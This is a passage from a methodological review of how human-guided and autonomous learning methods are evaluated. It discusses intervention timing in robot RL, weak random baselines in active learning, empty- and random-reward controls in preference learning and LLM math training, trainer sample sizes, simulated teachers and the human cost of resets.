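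The evidence on when to intervene is less consistent. Help from the start did harm in the simulated nut task, yet Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend intervening most at the start, and their robots learned well, possibly because their tasks were much quicker to learn. The memory-card robot needed 32,000 steps in total, and it usually started with the card already in its gripper. In the nut task, the learner without an operator went about 80,000 steps before its first success. A robot that is helped from the start can soon earn rewards by itself if the task is quick to learn, but it may go for hours without succeeding alone if the task is slow to learn.

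Automatic help can also reduce performance if it continues too long. When Liu and colleagues left AutoSERL's corrections on throughout training on the drawer task, instead of stopping them as usual, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Lin and colleagues' system addresses this problem by regularly making the robot act alone for a while, and for longer when the robot does well.

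With such periods in place, the timing of each intervention may matter less than expected. Lin and colleagues tested a version of their system that chose between the policy and the two helpers at random, with fixed probabilities. It reached 75% on the ring task and 80% on the towel task, while HIL-SERL, in which a person decided when to step in, reached 83% and 75%. When their system learned when to help, it reached 88% and 85%. The helpers' actions also differed from the operator's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human timing. A test that did would need to keep the operator and the number of corrections the same and vary only when the operator steps in.

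## What did re-evaluations of active and preference learning find?

Some re-tests of active learning come from researchers with no method of their own to promote, unlike the re-runs of HIL-SERL. In active learning, the model selects which examples a person labels. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, so the natural control is to label the same number of examples picked at random.

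A typical experiment starts with a small set of labelled images. The researchers train a classifier on them, and a query method then picks the next batch to label, such as the images with the least certain predictions or those least like the training images. They add the new labels, retrain the classifier and repeat. Most experiments use datasets that people have already labelled, so software reveals each label on request.

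These experiments test whether it matters which examples a person labels. They don't measure whether having a person helps, because both arms use human labels. They also show how much a result can depend on the quality of the baseline. Semi-supervised learning is a closer counterpart to an autonomous learner, because it needs few labels and learns from the unlabelled examples.

### Better training with the same random labels

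In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) re-tested seven query methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They noticed that most earlier studies had neglected newer forms of regularisation, which stop a large network from memorising its few labelled images.

They added random augmentation, which distorts the training images in a different way each time, and stochastic weight averaging, which combines snapshots of the network from several points in training. Both work regardless of how the images were chosen, so a random baseline can benefit from them as much as any query method.

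The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that different researchers got from random labelling.

| Random baseline | CIFAR-10, 10% labelled | CIFAR-10, 20% labelled | CIFAR-10, 40% labelled | CIFAR-100, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published with the query method VAAL | 61.4 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 35.4 |
| Published with the query method Core-Set | 60 | 68 | 74 | 37 |
| Re-run, ordinary training | 69.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 34.0 |
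| Re-run, regularised | 79.9 | 86.2 | 89.7 | 43.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the published baselines scored 7 to 10 points lower than a baseline re-run with ordinary training and 14 to 20 points lower than one re-run with regularisation. On CIFAR-100, only the regularised baseline was clearly better than the published ones.

On CIFAR-10, the regularised classifier was more accurate with 20% of the data labelled than the ordinary one was with 40%. Even when Munjal and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels in each new batch, the regularised classifier reached 85.4% accuracy with 40% labelled, compared with 82.6% for ordinary training on correct labels.

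Even with ordinary training, no query method differed significantly from random labelling. The researchers ran each method 25 times, using five seeds for each of five starting sets. The standard deviation was 1 to 2.5 points, so a study with only one or two runs could easily have found an apparent gain by luck.

Gains did appear under particular conditions. In one test, the researchers chose images using one type of network and then trained another type on them. With 20% of the images labelled, the second network scored 75.7% when VAAL chose the images and 74.1% when they were chosen at random. When the researchers switched to a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the network's weights, random labelling scored 80.1% and VAAL 79.6%. With the original optimiser and regularisation, random labelling scored 86.7% and VAAL 86.6%.

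Even with regularisation, VAAL kept a small lead over random labelling on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. The lead was 1.3 points with 15% of the images labelled and 0.4 points with 25%. Each figure comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence for or against a real gain.

### How common are weak random baselines?

In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023), Lüth, Bungert and colleagues compared random baselines from many papers. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, eight earlier papers that used the same type of network reported accuracies of 45 to 55%, while Lüth and colleagues got 72.4%. With 5,000 labelled images, they got 85.5%, compared with 84.7% for Munjal and colleagues and 73 to 81% in six other papers. Some of these figures are readings from graphs, but the gaps are too large for reading errors to explain.

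A small search was enough to produce the improvement. For standard training, Lüth and colleagues tried all eight combinations of two learning rates, two values of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two kinds of image distortion. They chose the best combination before the first query and kept it for the rest of the experiment.

Their baseline had one advantage, because they chose the settings using a validation set five times as large as the starting training set. An experiment that started with 1,000 labelled images had 5,000 more for validation, and a real project would have to pay for those labels too.

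### When does choosing the examples help?

The same study shows where active learning can be worthwhile. Lüth and colleagues tested four query methods on five datasets. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the range of label counts, for their largest labelling budget and standard training. BADGE selects varied images that the model is uncertain about, while Core-Set selects only for variety.

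| Dataset | Class sizes | Random | BADGE | Core-Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | equal | 85.3 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | equal | 64.7 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 LT | made unequal | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| MIO-TCD, traffic images | unequal | 60.7 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| ISIC-2019, skin lesions | unequal | 52.7 | 56.3 | 57.1 |

The gains are larger when some classes are rare. If 2% of the images belong to a class, labeling 100 random images yields only two examples of it on average, yet the score counts every class equally. A query method that finds more examples of the rare class therefore has an advantage.

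A stronger baseline can still remove that advantage. When Lüth and colleagues pretrained the network on the unlabelled images, random labelling's score on MIO-TCD rose from 60.7% to 69.8%, while Core-Set's fell from 71.0% to 67.0%. Core-Set went from leading random labelling by about ten points to trailing it by about three. With pretraining, BADGE still beat random labelling, scoring 71.7%, but BALD, another query method, fell to 60.4%.

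A lab with a new dataset can't easily tell in advance which method will fail, because testing each method would require its own set of labels. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox" and therefore recommend testing methods on datasets that weren't used to develop them. BADGE was the most reliable method in their tests and was rarely significantly worse than labelling randomly chosen examples.

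Active learning can also fail when labels are scarce, which is when people most want to save them. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, studied methods that request labels for the examples closest to the boundary between two classes. They proved that for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, these methods can do worse than labelling randomly chosen examples when there are far fewer labels than features. This holds even if every label is correct and the method is given the ideal boundary.

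Suppose one feature separates the classes and the other 999 are noise. Examples near the boundary hardly differ on the useful feature, so the classifier relies more on accidental differences in the others. In the proof, the error rises with a quantity of roughly this form:

√(d/n) / m

Here d is the number of features, n the number of labels, and m the average distance of the labelled examples from the boundary. With 1,000 features and 100 labels, the quantity is about 1.6 if m is 2 and 6.3 if m is 0.5. Querying near the boundary makes m smaller, which raises the quantity. With enough labels, the noise averages out, and methods that query there can then need far fewer labels than random labelling.

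Țifrea and colleagues saw the same pattern on a range of real datasets. This pattern may also partly explain why querying the most uncertain images on CIFAR-10 did worse than random labelling in tests by Lüth and colleagues, by about four points in runs that started with 50 labels.

McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies, mostly about identifying animals in sound recordings and camera-trap photos, and found that the studies often reported headline label savings without a random baseline. In the seven cases that gave both a baseline and a usable figure, active learning reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 64%, and by as much as 89%.

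Those savings are substantial, and active learning should do well when some classes, such as rare species, have far fewer examples than others. But seven results are a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to report a saving when it is large. In one study of long environmental recordings, one of the seven query methods never beat random labelling, and the other six beat it at least some of the time. McEwen and colleagues also warn that savings above 99% may partly reflect repetitive data. If a camera takes thousands of nearly identical photos, a small random sample may be almost as good.

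The review also found that studies almost never count the labels used for validation. Suppose random labelling needs 1,000 training labels and active learning needs 360, a saving of 64%. If each also needs 500 validation labels, the totals are 1,500 and 860, and the saving falls to 43%. Reusing the training labels for validation doesn't solve the problem, because the query method is designed to pick unusual or difficult examples.

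### Semi-supervised learning as the rival

Lüth and colleagues also tested FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that uses the classifier's high-confidence predictions on unlabelled images as training labels. FixMatch reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with labels for 50 randomly chosen images. Standard training reached 25% with 50 labels and needed 10,000 to match FixMatch. No query method saved nearly as many labels.

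FixMatch was much less useful on the two real-world datasets. On MIO-TCD, its best setting reached only 36% with 275 labels, and the researchers dropped it because it was not substantially better than standard training. It also took around 80 times as long to train. The small network and shortened training may have hurt its results, but such methods had been developed largely on datasets like CIFAR, where the results looked best.

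Some active learning methods use the unlabelled images. VAAL, for example, trains a separate network on them to decide which images to have labelled, while the usual random baseline ignores them. Munjal and colleagues argue that semi-supervised learning is therefore the better baseline for such methods.

### Learning from preferences when any reward will do

Preference learning raises a different problem, because a policy can do well even if its reward contains no useful information. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes learning rewards from people's choices between recorded clips, then training a policy on the stored recordings. Shin and colleagues first checked whether the standard test tasks needed a reward at all by replacing every reward in the data with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and training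 the policy as usual.

On 12 of 17 datasets, the better of these empty rewards kept more than four-fifths of the improvement that the true reward gave over a low reference score. For example, on recordings of a moderately skilled two-legged "cheetah", the score was 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with the average reward and 3,898 with zero rewards. On several datasets, the better empty reward matched or beat the true reward.

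The algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, explains why. It imitates each recorded action with a weight of

exp(A/β),

where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is plain behaviour cloning. On narrow data from an expert, copying is already a good strategy, and a reward has few bad actions to filter out.

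The expert results, however, are weak evidence about whether the reward was needed. Even with the true reward, the cheetah scored only 468 on expert data, far below its score on the medium-quality data, so the tie was between two poor policies.

A constant reward can still guide learning. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright. That may be why the average reward beat zero rewards on all five datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

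The reward mattered most in the mazes, where the recordings showed a ball travelling to randomly chosen places. Copying these recordings produces wandering, so the algorithm needs a reward that identifies the goal. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score with the true reward.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Reward learned from random comparisons | Reward learned from chosen comparisons |
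|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −16 | 72 | 86 |
| Cheetah, medium-quality data | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 104 | 90 | 94 |

Only the mazes provide good evidence that the policy learned something from the comparisons, and 10 to 15 comparisons were enough there. Without the first column, all four rows would look like successes for preference learning. On Hopper, the constant reward did better than either learned reward.

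A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in the table. In a pilot study where six people made the comparisons instead, the best version scored 122.6 on the medium maze. The true reward gave 134.6 and the constant reward 30.5, so the human preferences carried information.

In Shin and colleagues' results, choosing comparisons on which several reward models disagree beat random comparisons on four of the five tasks where the reward mattered, though they conclude that it did so on all five. On the other task, which involved merging traffic, random comparisons led by 110 to 89. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

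A constant or random signal is a necessary control because training can improve a policy for reasons unrelated to the feedback, such as copying good data, exploring more or surviving longer. *GUIDE* could have included a similar control for real-time ratings by replaying each trainer's ratings in a random order. This would have kept the number of ratings and their average but removed their connection with the behaviour.

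### Random rewards for language models

The same control gave a surprising result in language models. To improve a model's mathematics, researchers often have it write several answers to a problem, check them automatically against the known answer, and make the correct ones more likely. The experiments test whether an improvement comes from the content of the feedback. They provide no direct evidence about human guidance, because no person gives feedback during this training.

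In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Answers rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

Correct feedback raised the score by 29.1 points over the untrained model, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. That leaves 7.7 points for knowing which answers were right. With only the untrained model as a baseline, all 29.1 points would have been attributed to correct feedback.

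The effect of random or incorrect rewards depended heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research synthesis, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same outcome for Qwen and Llama, but only marginal gains for a version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding incorrect answers raised the scores of the newer Qwen3-8B, while the scores of Llama and OLMo stayed low on all six tests.

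Researchers disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards* proposes a side effect of clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a word at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because no probability can exceed 1. The rule may therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen is working through problems in code, which often leads to the right answer. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by a co-author, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

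Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains in other model families and attributes them to the model's strength, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when a model is usually right.

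Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these ideas on saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of training. They generated new arithmetic problems so the model could not have memorised the answers. At the end of the first main stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the next stage began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

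Neither Qwen nor memorised test questions can therefore be the whole explanation. But the effect was unstable across 12 versions from the later stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions on the same answers and random rewards. The later version gained more, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains either. In another test, they replaced the problems with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The training may partly have taught the model to use abilities it already had.

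The best runs improved far more than the average run. When the later version trained on answers from the earlier one, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points.

### Was the untrained model scored too low?

A language model's score before training depends on how researchers present the question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that using Qwen's official chat format with its base models substantially lowered their scores, so studies that used this format probably underestimated the starting score. Some of the improvement they measured may therefore come from the model adapting to the format.

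*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports a large improvement without any training. Irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, like the team's others, the gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several recent papers on reinforcement learning reported scores for their base models that were too low. They propose that a model trained this way should at least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, a comparison that takes almost no extra work. Comparing against training with a random reward can't replace this check, because both the random reward and the real one will appear to help if the starting score is too low.

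## How many trainers are needed, and can simulated ones stand in?

A human-guided method's result depends on the trainer as well as the random seed. Some trainers react faster or judge behaviour more consistently than others, and a study with one trainer can't show how much of its result is due to that person.

### Why more seeds can't replace more people

Suppose n trainers each train the method m times with different seeds. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between trainers, and σ_S the standard deviation between runs by the same trainer. If the trainers are a random sample, the variance of the average result is

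σ_T²/n + σ_S²/(nm).

Adding runs per trainer shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard error (the square root of this variance) when σ_T is 15 points and σ_S is 10 points.

| Trainers | Runs each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15.3 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 points |

Fifty runs give a much more precise estimate when 50 people do one each than when five people do ten each. With five trainers, the standard error would be 6.7 points even with unlimited runs.

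The first row shows a common mistake, in which a designer trains the method ten times and treats the runs as independent. The designer would report a standard error of 3.2 points (10/√10). That figure is right for the method's performance with this designer, but the uncertainty about its performance with trainers in general is almost five times as large.

One run per trainer is enough to estimate the average and its standard error. Separating the variation between trainers from the variation between seeds requires some trainers to repeat the task.

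Smaller effects take more trainers to detect. With the same standard deviations and one run per trainer, five or six trainers give a study an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 30 points at the usual 5% significance level. A lead of 10 points takes about 28 trainers, and a lead of 5 points takes just over 100. These figures assume that the baseline's average is known exactly.

An autonomous learner has no trainer, so its results vary only with the random seed, but five seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points still give a standard error of 4.5. In a study with 50 trainers and five baseline seeds, the baseline's average is less certain than the human-trained arm's, and the difference between them has a standard error of 5.1 points. Running the baseline with 50 seeds would cut this to 2.9 without any more human work.

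### Uncertainty from the final test

Each trained policy also gets a limited number of test attempts. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p over N attempts, √(p(1 − p)/N), gives zero when every attempt succeeds, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. When all N attempts succeed, its upper end is 100% and its lower end is

N/(N + z²),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the lower end is 50/53.84, or about 93%. HIL-SERL and AutoSERL both scored 50 out of 50 on the plug task, so their true success rates could differ by several points. For 20 out of 20, the interval reaches down to 84%.

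Even a large gap between two methods can be uncertain if each is tested only a few times. *Q-OIL* includes a task in which a two-armed robot pours coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The Q-OIL method succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the competing method in three of ten. The Wilson intervals are 40 to 89% and 11 to 60%, which overlap considerably.

These intervals describe one trained policy, as in the single-run robot comparisons discussed earlier, so they don't show what a different seed or trainer would have produced.

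### GUIDE's 50 trainers

GUIDE's large group of trainers shows how much people differ. Before the training sessions, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone six short cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating a shape, predicting where a moving ball would go and clicking as soon as the screen changed colour. They plotted GUIDE's results twice, once for all 50 people and once for the 15 with the highest test scores.

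Reporting this subgroup is legitimate because the tests came before training and another lab could use them to choose its trainers. The results for the 15 estimate what a lab could achieve by screening trainers, while the results for all 50 are closer to what it would get from whoever was available.

Selecting trainers can raise the average result considerably. If test scores correlate with training results at r, picking the top 30% of people raises the expected average by about 1.16 × r standard deviations. With the spread assumed above, one run per person has a standard deviation of 18 points, so a correlation of 0.45 would add about 9 points. Picking the 15 best trainers after seeing their results would add about 21. An autonomous baseline without such selection would fall behind by that much even if the two methods were equally good on average.

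The actual correlation is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report it as 7.522, but a Pearson correlation must lie between −1 and 1. Both the preprint and the NeurIPS conference version give this number. The decimal point may be misplaced, but 0.7522 doesn't fit well with the reported p-value of 0.001. With 50 people, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, while 0.75 would give a p-value far below one in a million. Either the p-value is only an upper limit or there is another error.

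Their claims about individual tests need similar caution. They found that people with quick reflexes tended to train better agents for Hide-and-Seek, which is plausible because the software assumed the same reaction delay for everyone. But six tests and three tasks make 18 pairings, and about one of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

GUIDE's headline figures also seem to come from the selected group. Zhang and colleagues first report a lead of up to 50 points over Deep TAMER, then a lead of up to 40 points for all 50 trainers, so the larger figure probably comes from the top 15. The same may be true of the 30-point lead over DDPG, since for the full group they say only that GUIDE won "by a large margin". The analysis of how quickly learners explored the maze compared guided learners from only the top 15 with five DDPG seeds, and this selection could explain some of the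 early difference in exploration.

One plot from the 50-person study is a good model for other studies. It shows the percentage of people who had trained an agent to each performance milestone after 2, 6, 10 and 20 minutes. An average of 60% could mean that everyone reached about 60%, or that two thirds reached 90% and the rest made no progress, and a lab planning to use the method would want to know which. On the two maze tasks, more people reached the milestones with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. The plot leaves out DDPG, though the share of DDPG seeds that reached each milestone would have been a natural comparison.

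Pooling trainers can cancel some of their individual quirks, as in the voting variant of Ji and Chen's follow-up. But 50 people who jointly produce one reward count statistically as one sample, a single panel. Running more random seeds with that reward doesn't show how a reward from another 50 people would perform.

### Building a simulated teacher

Recruiting dozens of people for every experiment is slow, so researchers often use a simulated teacher, a program that takes the human's place. When the feedback is a preference between two clips, the simplest simulated teacher adds up the true reward in each and always picks the clip with the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had tested their methods with this perfect teacher, and built a benchmark, *B-Pref*, with more human-like simulated teachers.

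Their starting point is a standard model of noisy choice. The teacher prefers clip A to clip B with probability

exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)),

where R is a clip's total reward and β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. If β is 1 and A's total is 3 points higher, the teacher picks A 95% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, it picks A 52% of the time, which is almost a coin toss. The result depends on the scale of the reward, so β = 1 can mean a careless teacher on one task and a nearly perfect one on another.

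Lee and colleagues made a teacher short-sighted by multiplying each step's reward by γ raised to the power of the step's distance from the end of the clip. They tested six teachers, each differing from the perfect one in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the formula above with β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip get about 65% of the weight |
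| Mistaken | Gives the perfect answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie-calling | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

They ran two preference-learning algorithms ten times each on four simulated tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-calling teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-calling teachers gave better results than the perfect one. The perfect teacher has to choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and these forced choices may teach the reward model little that is useful.

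More recent results show that a few errors can matter a lot. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested preference learning on a button-pressing task with a simulated robot arm, with and without a rough hand-written reward to start from. Training on the true reward gave a success rate of 99 to 100%.

| Simulated teacher | Preferences alone | With the hand-written reward | Lead |
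|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 71.8% | 98.5% | 27 points |
| 10% mistakes | 16.0% | 98.8% | 83 points |
| 15% mistakes | 2.3% | 46.0% | 44 points |

The new method's lead ranges from 27 to 83 points, depending on which flaw the researchers simulate. The rows aren't fully comparable, because Cao and colleagues used a different preference-learning algorithm and a shorter training time for the noisy teacher. But the type of error probably matters too. The noisy teacher errs mainly on close calls, where a wrong answer does little harm, whereas the mistaken teacher is as likely to prefer a complete failure to a success as it is to get a close call wrong.

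Real people's errors may follow neither pattern. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the mistaken teacher because it had been the most damaging, and reasoned that a method able to handle it should adapt to easier cases. Their method discards answers that disagree with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that disagree very strongly. This makes sense if mistakes are scattered at random. But if a camera angle makes a near miss look like a success, a person may make the same mistake every time. The reward model could then learn the mistake and start rejecting correct answers.

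A test with real people can show whether simulated trainers can stand in for them only if the people have to judge for themselves. Cao and colleagues' method again beat preference learning alone when five volunteers chose between pairs of clips on a window-opening task. But the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference", so the volunteers could have picked the clip with the higher number, as the perfect simulated teacher does.

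### How real interventions differ from simulated ones

Simulating interventions is harder, because the program must decide when to take over as well as what to do. A common approach is to intervene whenever the robot's next action is much worse than an expert policy's. *Q-OIL* compared this rule with recordings of the eight people in its user study, who supervised 24 training runs. Although the recordings contain about 200,000 time steps, the sample size for any claim about how people differ is eight.

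The robot had made less progress in the steps before people took over than at other times, but the quality of its latest action was almost the same whether or not they stepped in. The researchers therefore built a simulated supervisor that tends to step in when the estimated value of the situation has risen too little over a recent window. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for the rule based on bad actions. It also raised many false alarms, as people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged.

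People's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before. According to the reference policy, completing the task took 3.16 times as many steps after a human correction as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for recorded demonstrations. A simulated supervisor that always acts like an expert would therefore make human guidance look too good.

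These figures may understate the quality of people's corrections, because the reference policy was trained with reinforcement learning and has its own way of doing each task. If a person grasps an object from the left and the reference policy has only learned to continue from the right, a sensible correction can get a low score. The researchers found that people and the trained robots often seemed to use different strategies.

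The choice of simulated supervisor also changed which method looked best. HIL, a baseline based on HIL-SERL, did better when the supervisor intervened at random times and worse when it intervened in response to bad actions, a rule that favoured the imitation method HG-DAgger. To find out which simulation to trust, the researchers had four people train six methods on two tasks. Training with the progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking of the six methods as the human sessions.

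The match is encouraging, but four people are too few to firmly establish a ranking of six methods. Two of the methods, HIL and RLIF, failed to learn within the time allowed, so their order may be luck. The researchers had also fitted the simulated supervisor to data from similar tasks and the same controls. They used a single human trainer on the main physical robot tasks, so those results can't show how much trainers vary.

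The simulated supervisor's skill also affects the results. The researchers generated its corrections with partly trained policies that succeeded about 50 to 70% of the time. When they used perfect policies instead, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest when corrections were poor, which its designers consider the realistic condition.

### A perfect oracle against a person

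Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, compared simulated and human advice on the same task. The learner had to cross a 12-by-12 grid without falling into a hole. Over 10,000 episodes, it earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. Before training, an adviser rated some of the squares, and the software made the learner more likely to move to squares rated good and less likely to move to those rated bad. An uncertainty setting, u, controlled the weight given to this advice, with 0 meaning full confidence.

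One simulated adviser, or oracle, rated every square, and another rated only the holes and the goal, about 20% of the grid. The human adviser rated 10% or 5%. The table gives the total reward.

| u | Oracle, all squares | Oracle, holes and goal | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

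Without advice, the learner collected 698. At full confidence, the person did nearly as well as either oracle while giving much less advice. At u = 0.4 and 0.8, the person who rated 10% of the squares averaged more than the oracle that rated the holes and goal, though Dagenais and David did not find the oracle significantly better or claim a clear win for the person. A person may therefore be able to contribute more than a simulated teacher with perfect information, because the choice of which squares to rate also matters.

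The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary human error. The only human trainer was one of the researchers, who could see the whole map, and the researchers chose the value of u rather than measuring how unsure the trainer was. They ran each condition 30 times, which averages out random variation in the learner's results but can't show how results would vary between trainers. They tuned the settings to favour the learner without advice, but it had only a sparse reward to learn from, so its low score is a weak baseline for autonomous learning.

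### Where simulation is good enough

Simulated teachers are easiest to justify when researchers want to compare many versions of a human-guided method. *B-Pref*, for example, combines two algorithms, six teachers, four tasks and ten runs, which makes 480 training sessions. Volunteers could not repeat them all without getting tired or improving with practice. A simulated teacher also applies the same rules to every method, and researchers can change one of its flaws at a time to see the effect. A win with several quite different simulated teachers is more convincing than a win with one.

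Error bars from such experiments leave out part of the uncertainty. A simulated teacher with fixed settings is a single trainer, so extra seeds reduce only the second term in the variance formula. Varying the settings from run to run would add some differences between trainers, but researchers would need data from real people to know how large those differences should be.

Simulated teachers need more care when a human-guided method is compared with an autonomous one, because any error in the simulation affects only the human-guided method. If the simulated teacher is too skilled, that method gets an advantage the baseline lacks. The teacher's feedback is also usually based on the true reward or an expert policy. If that reward is dense and the baseline learns from a sparse one, the comparison has the same fault as those that use real trainers and sparse-reward baselines. Lee and colleagues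 avoid this by dividing each method's score by that of a learner trained directly on the true reward.

Simulated teachers are therefore suitable for tuning a method, identifying which of its parts matter and dropping versions that fail even with good feedback. Testing a claim that people improve on autonomous learning requires real trainers. A pilot study with a few trainers, some of whom repeat the task, can give rough values for σ_T and σ_S, which can then be used in the formula to calculate how many people the full study needs.

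## How much human work does the autonomous baseline use?

Papers usually call a robot's learning autonomous if nobody chooses or corrects its actions during training, but people may still do all the work listed in the table.

| Work | When people do it | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the reward | Before training | New tasks |
| Recording demonstrations | Before training | New tasks, wider range of starting positions |
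| Setting up success detectors and movement limits | Before training | New tasks, new equipment |
| Resetting the scene | Between attempts | Number of attempts |
| Judging success | During or after each attempt | Number of attempts |
| Watching for danger | Throughout training | Hours of robot time |

Human-guided methods need most of this work too, so in some comparisons it cancels out, but not if the autonomous learner trains for longer, starts with more demonstrations or needs a better reward.

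### Resets

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the learner can go back to a starting position after every attempt. A simulator does this for free, but a robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it again. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, express this dependence as a number, ε, the probability of a reset at each step. If the learner takes action a in situation s, the probability that it finds itself in situation s′ is

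(1 − ε) p(s′ | s, a) + ε ρ(s′),

where p describes the normal effect of the action and ρ the choice of starting position. Resets then come every 1/ε steps on average. Typical experiments have one every 100 to 1,000 steps, which at ten steps per second means every 10 to 100 seconds. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably step in every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

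In tests of the standard algorithm SAC with 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets, performance fell sharply as the gaps grew, even for a simulated cheetah that only had to run across an endless plane. One cause was that each of SAC's value estimates depends on the next one, and without resets this chain can become extremely long. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah, but not for a simulated fish that had to reach a target, because the fish also has to leave the target before it can practise reaching it again.

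The EARL benchmark has six tasks, with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows the final scores, out of 1, on the three tasks with sparse rewards.

| Learner | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Alternates between doing and undoing the task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Practises a series of goals of increasing difficulty | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
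| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the peg task, the learner with frequent resets was reset every 200 steps and the others every 100,000, so its perfect score took 500 times as many resets. The first two tasks show that a robot can sometimes learn to do its own resetting, but this takes other help. The benchmark supplied demonstrations of both doing and undoing these tasks, including ten of removing the peg.

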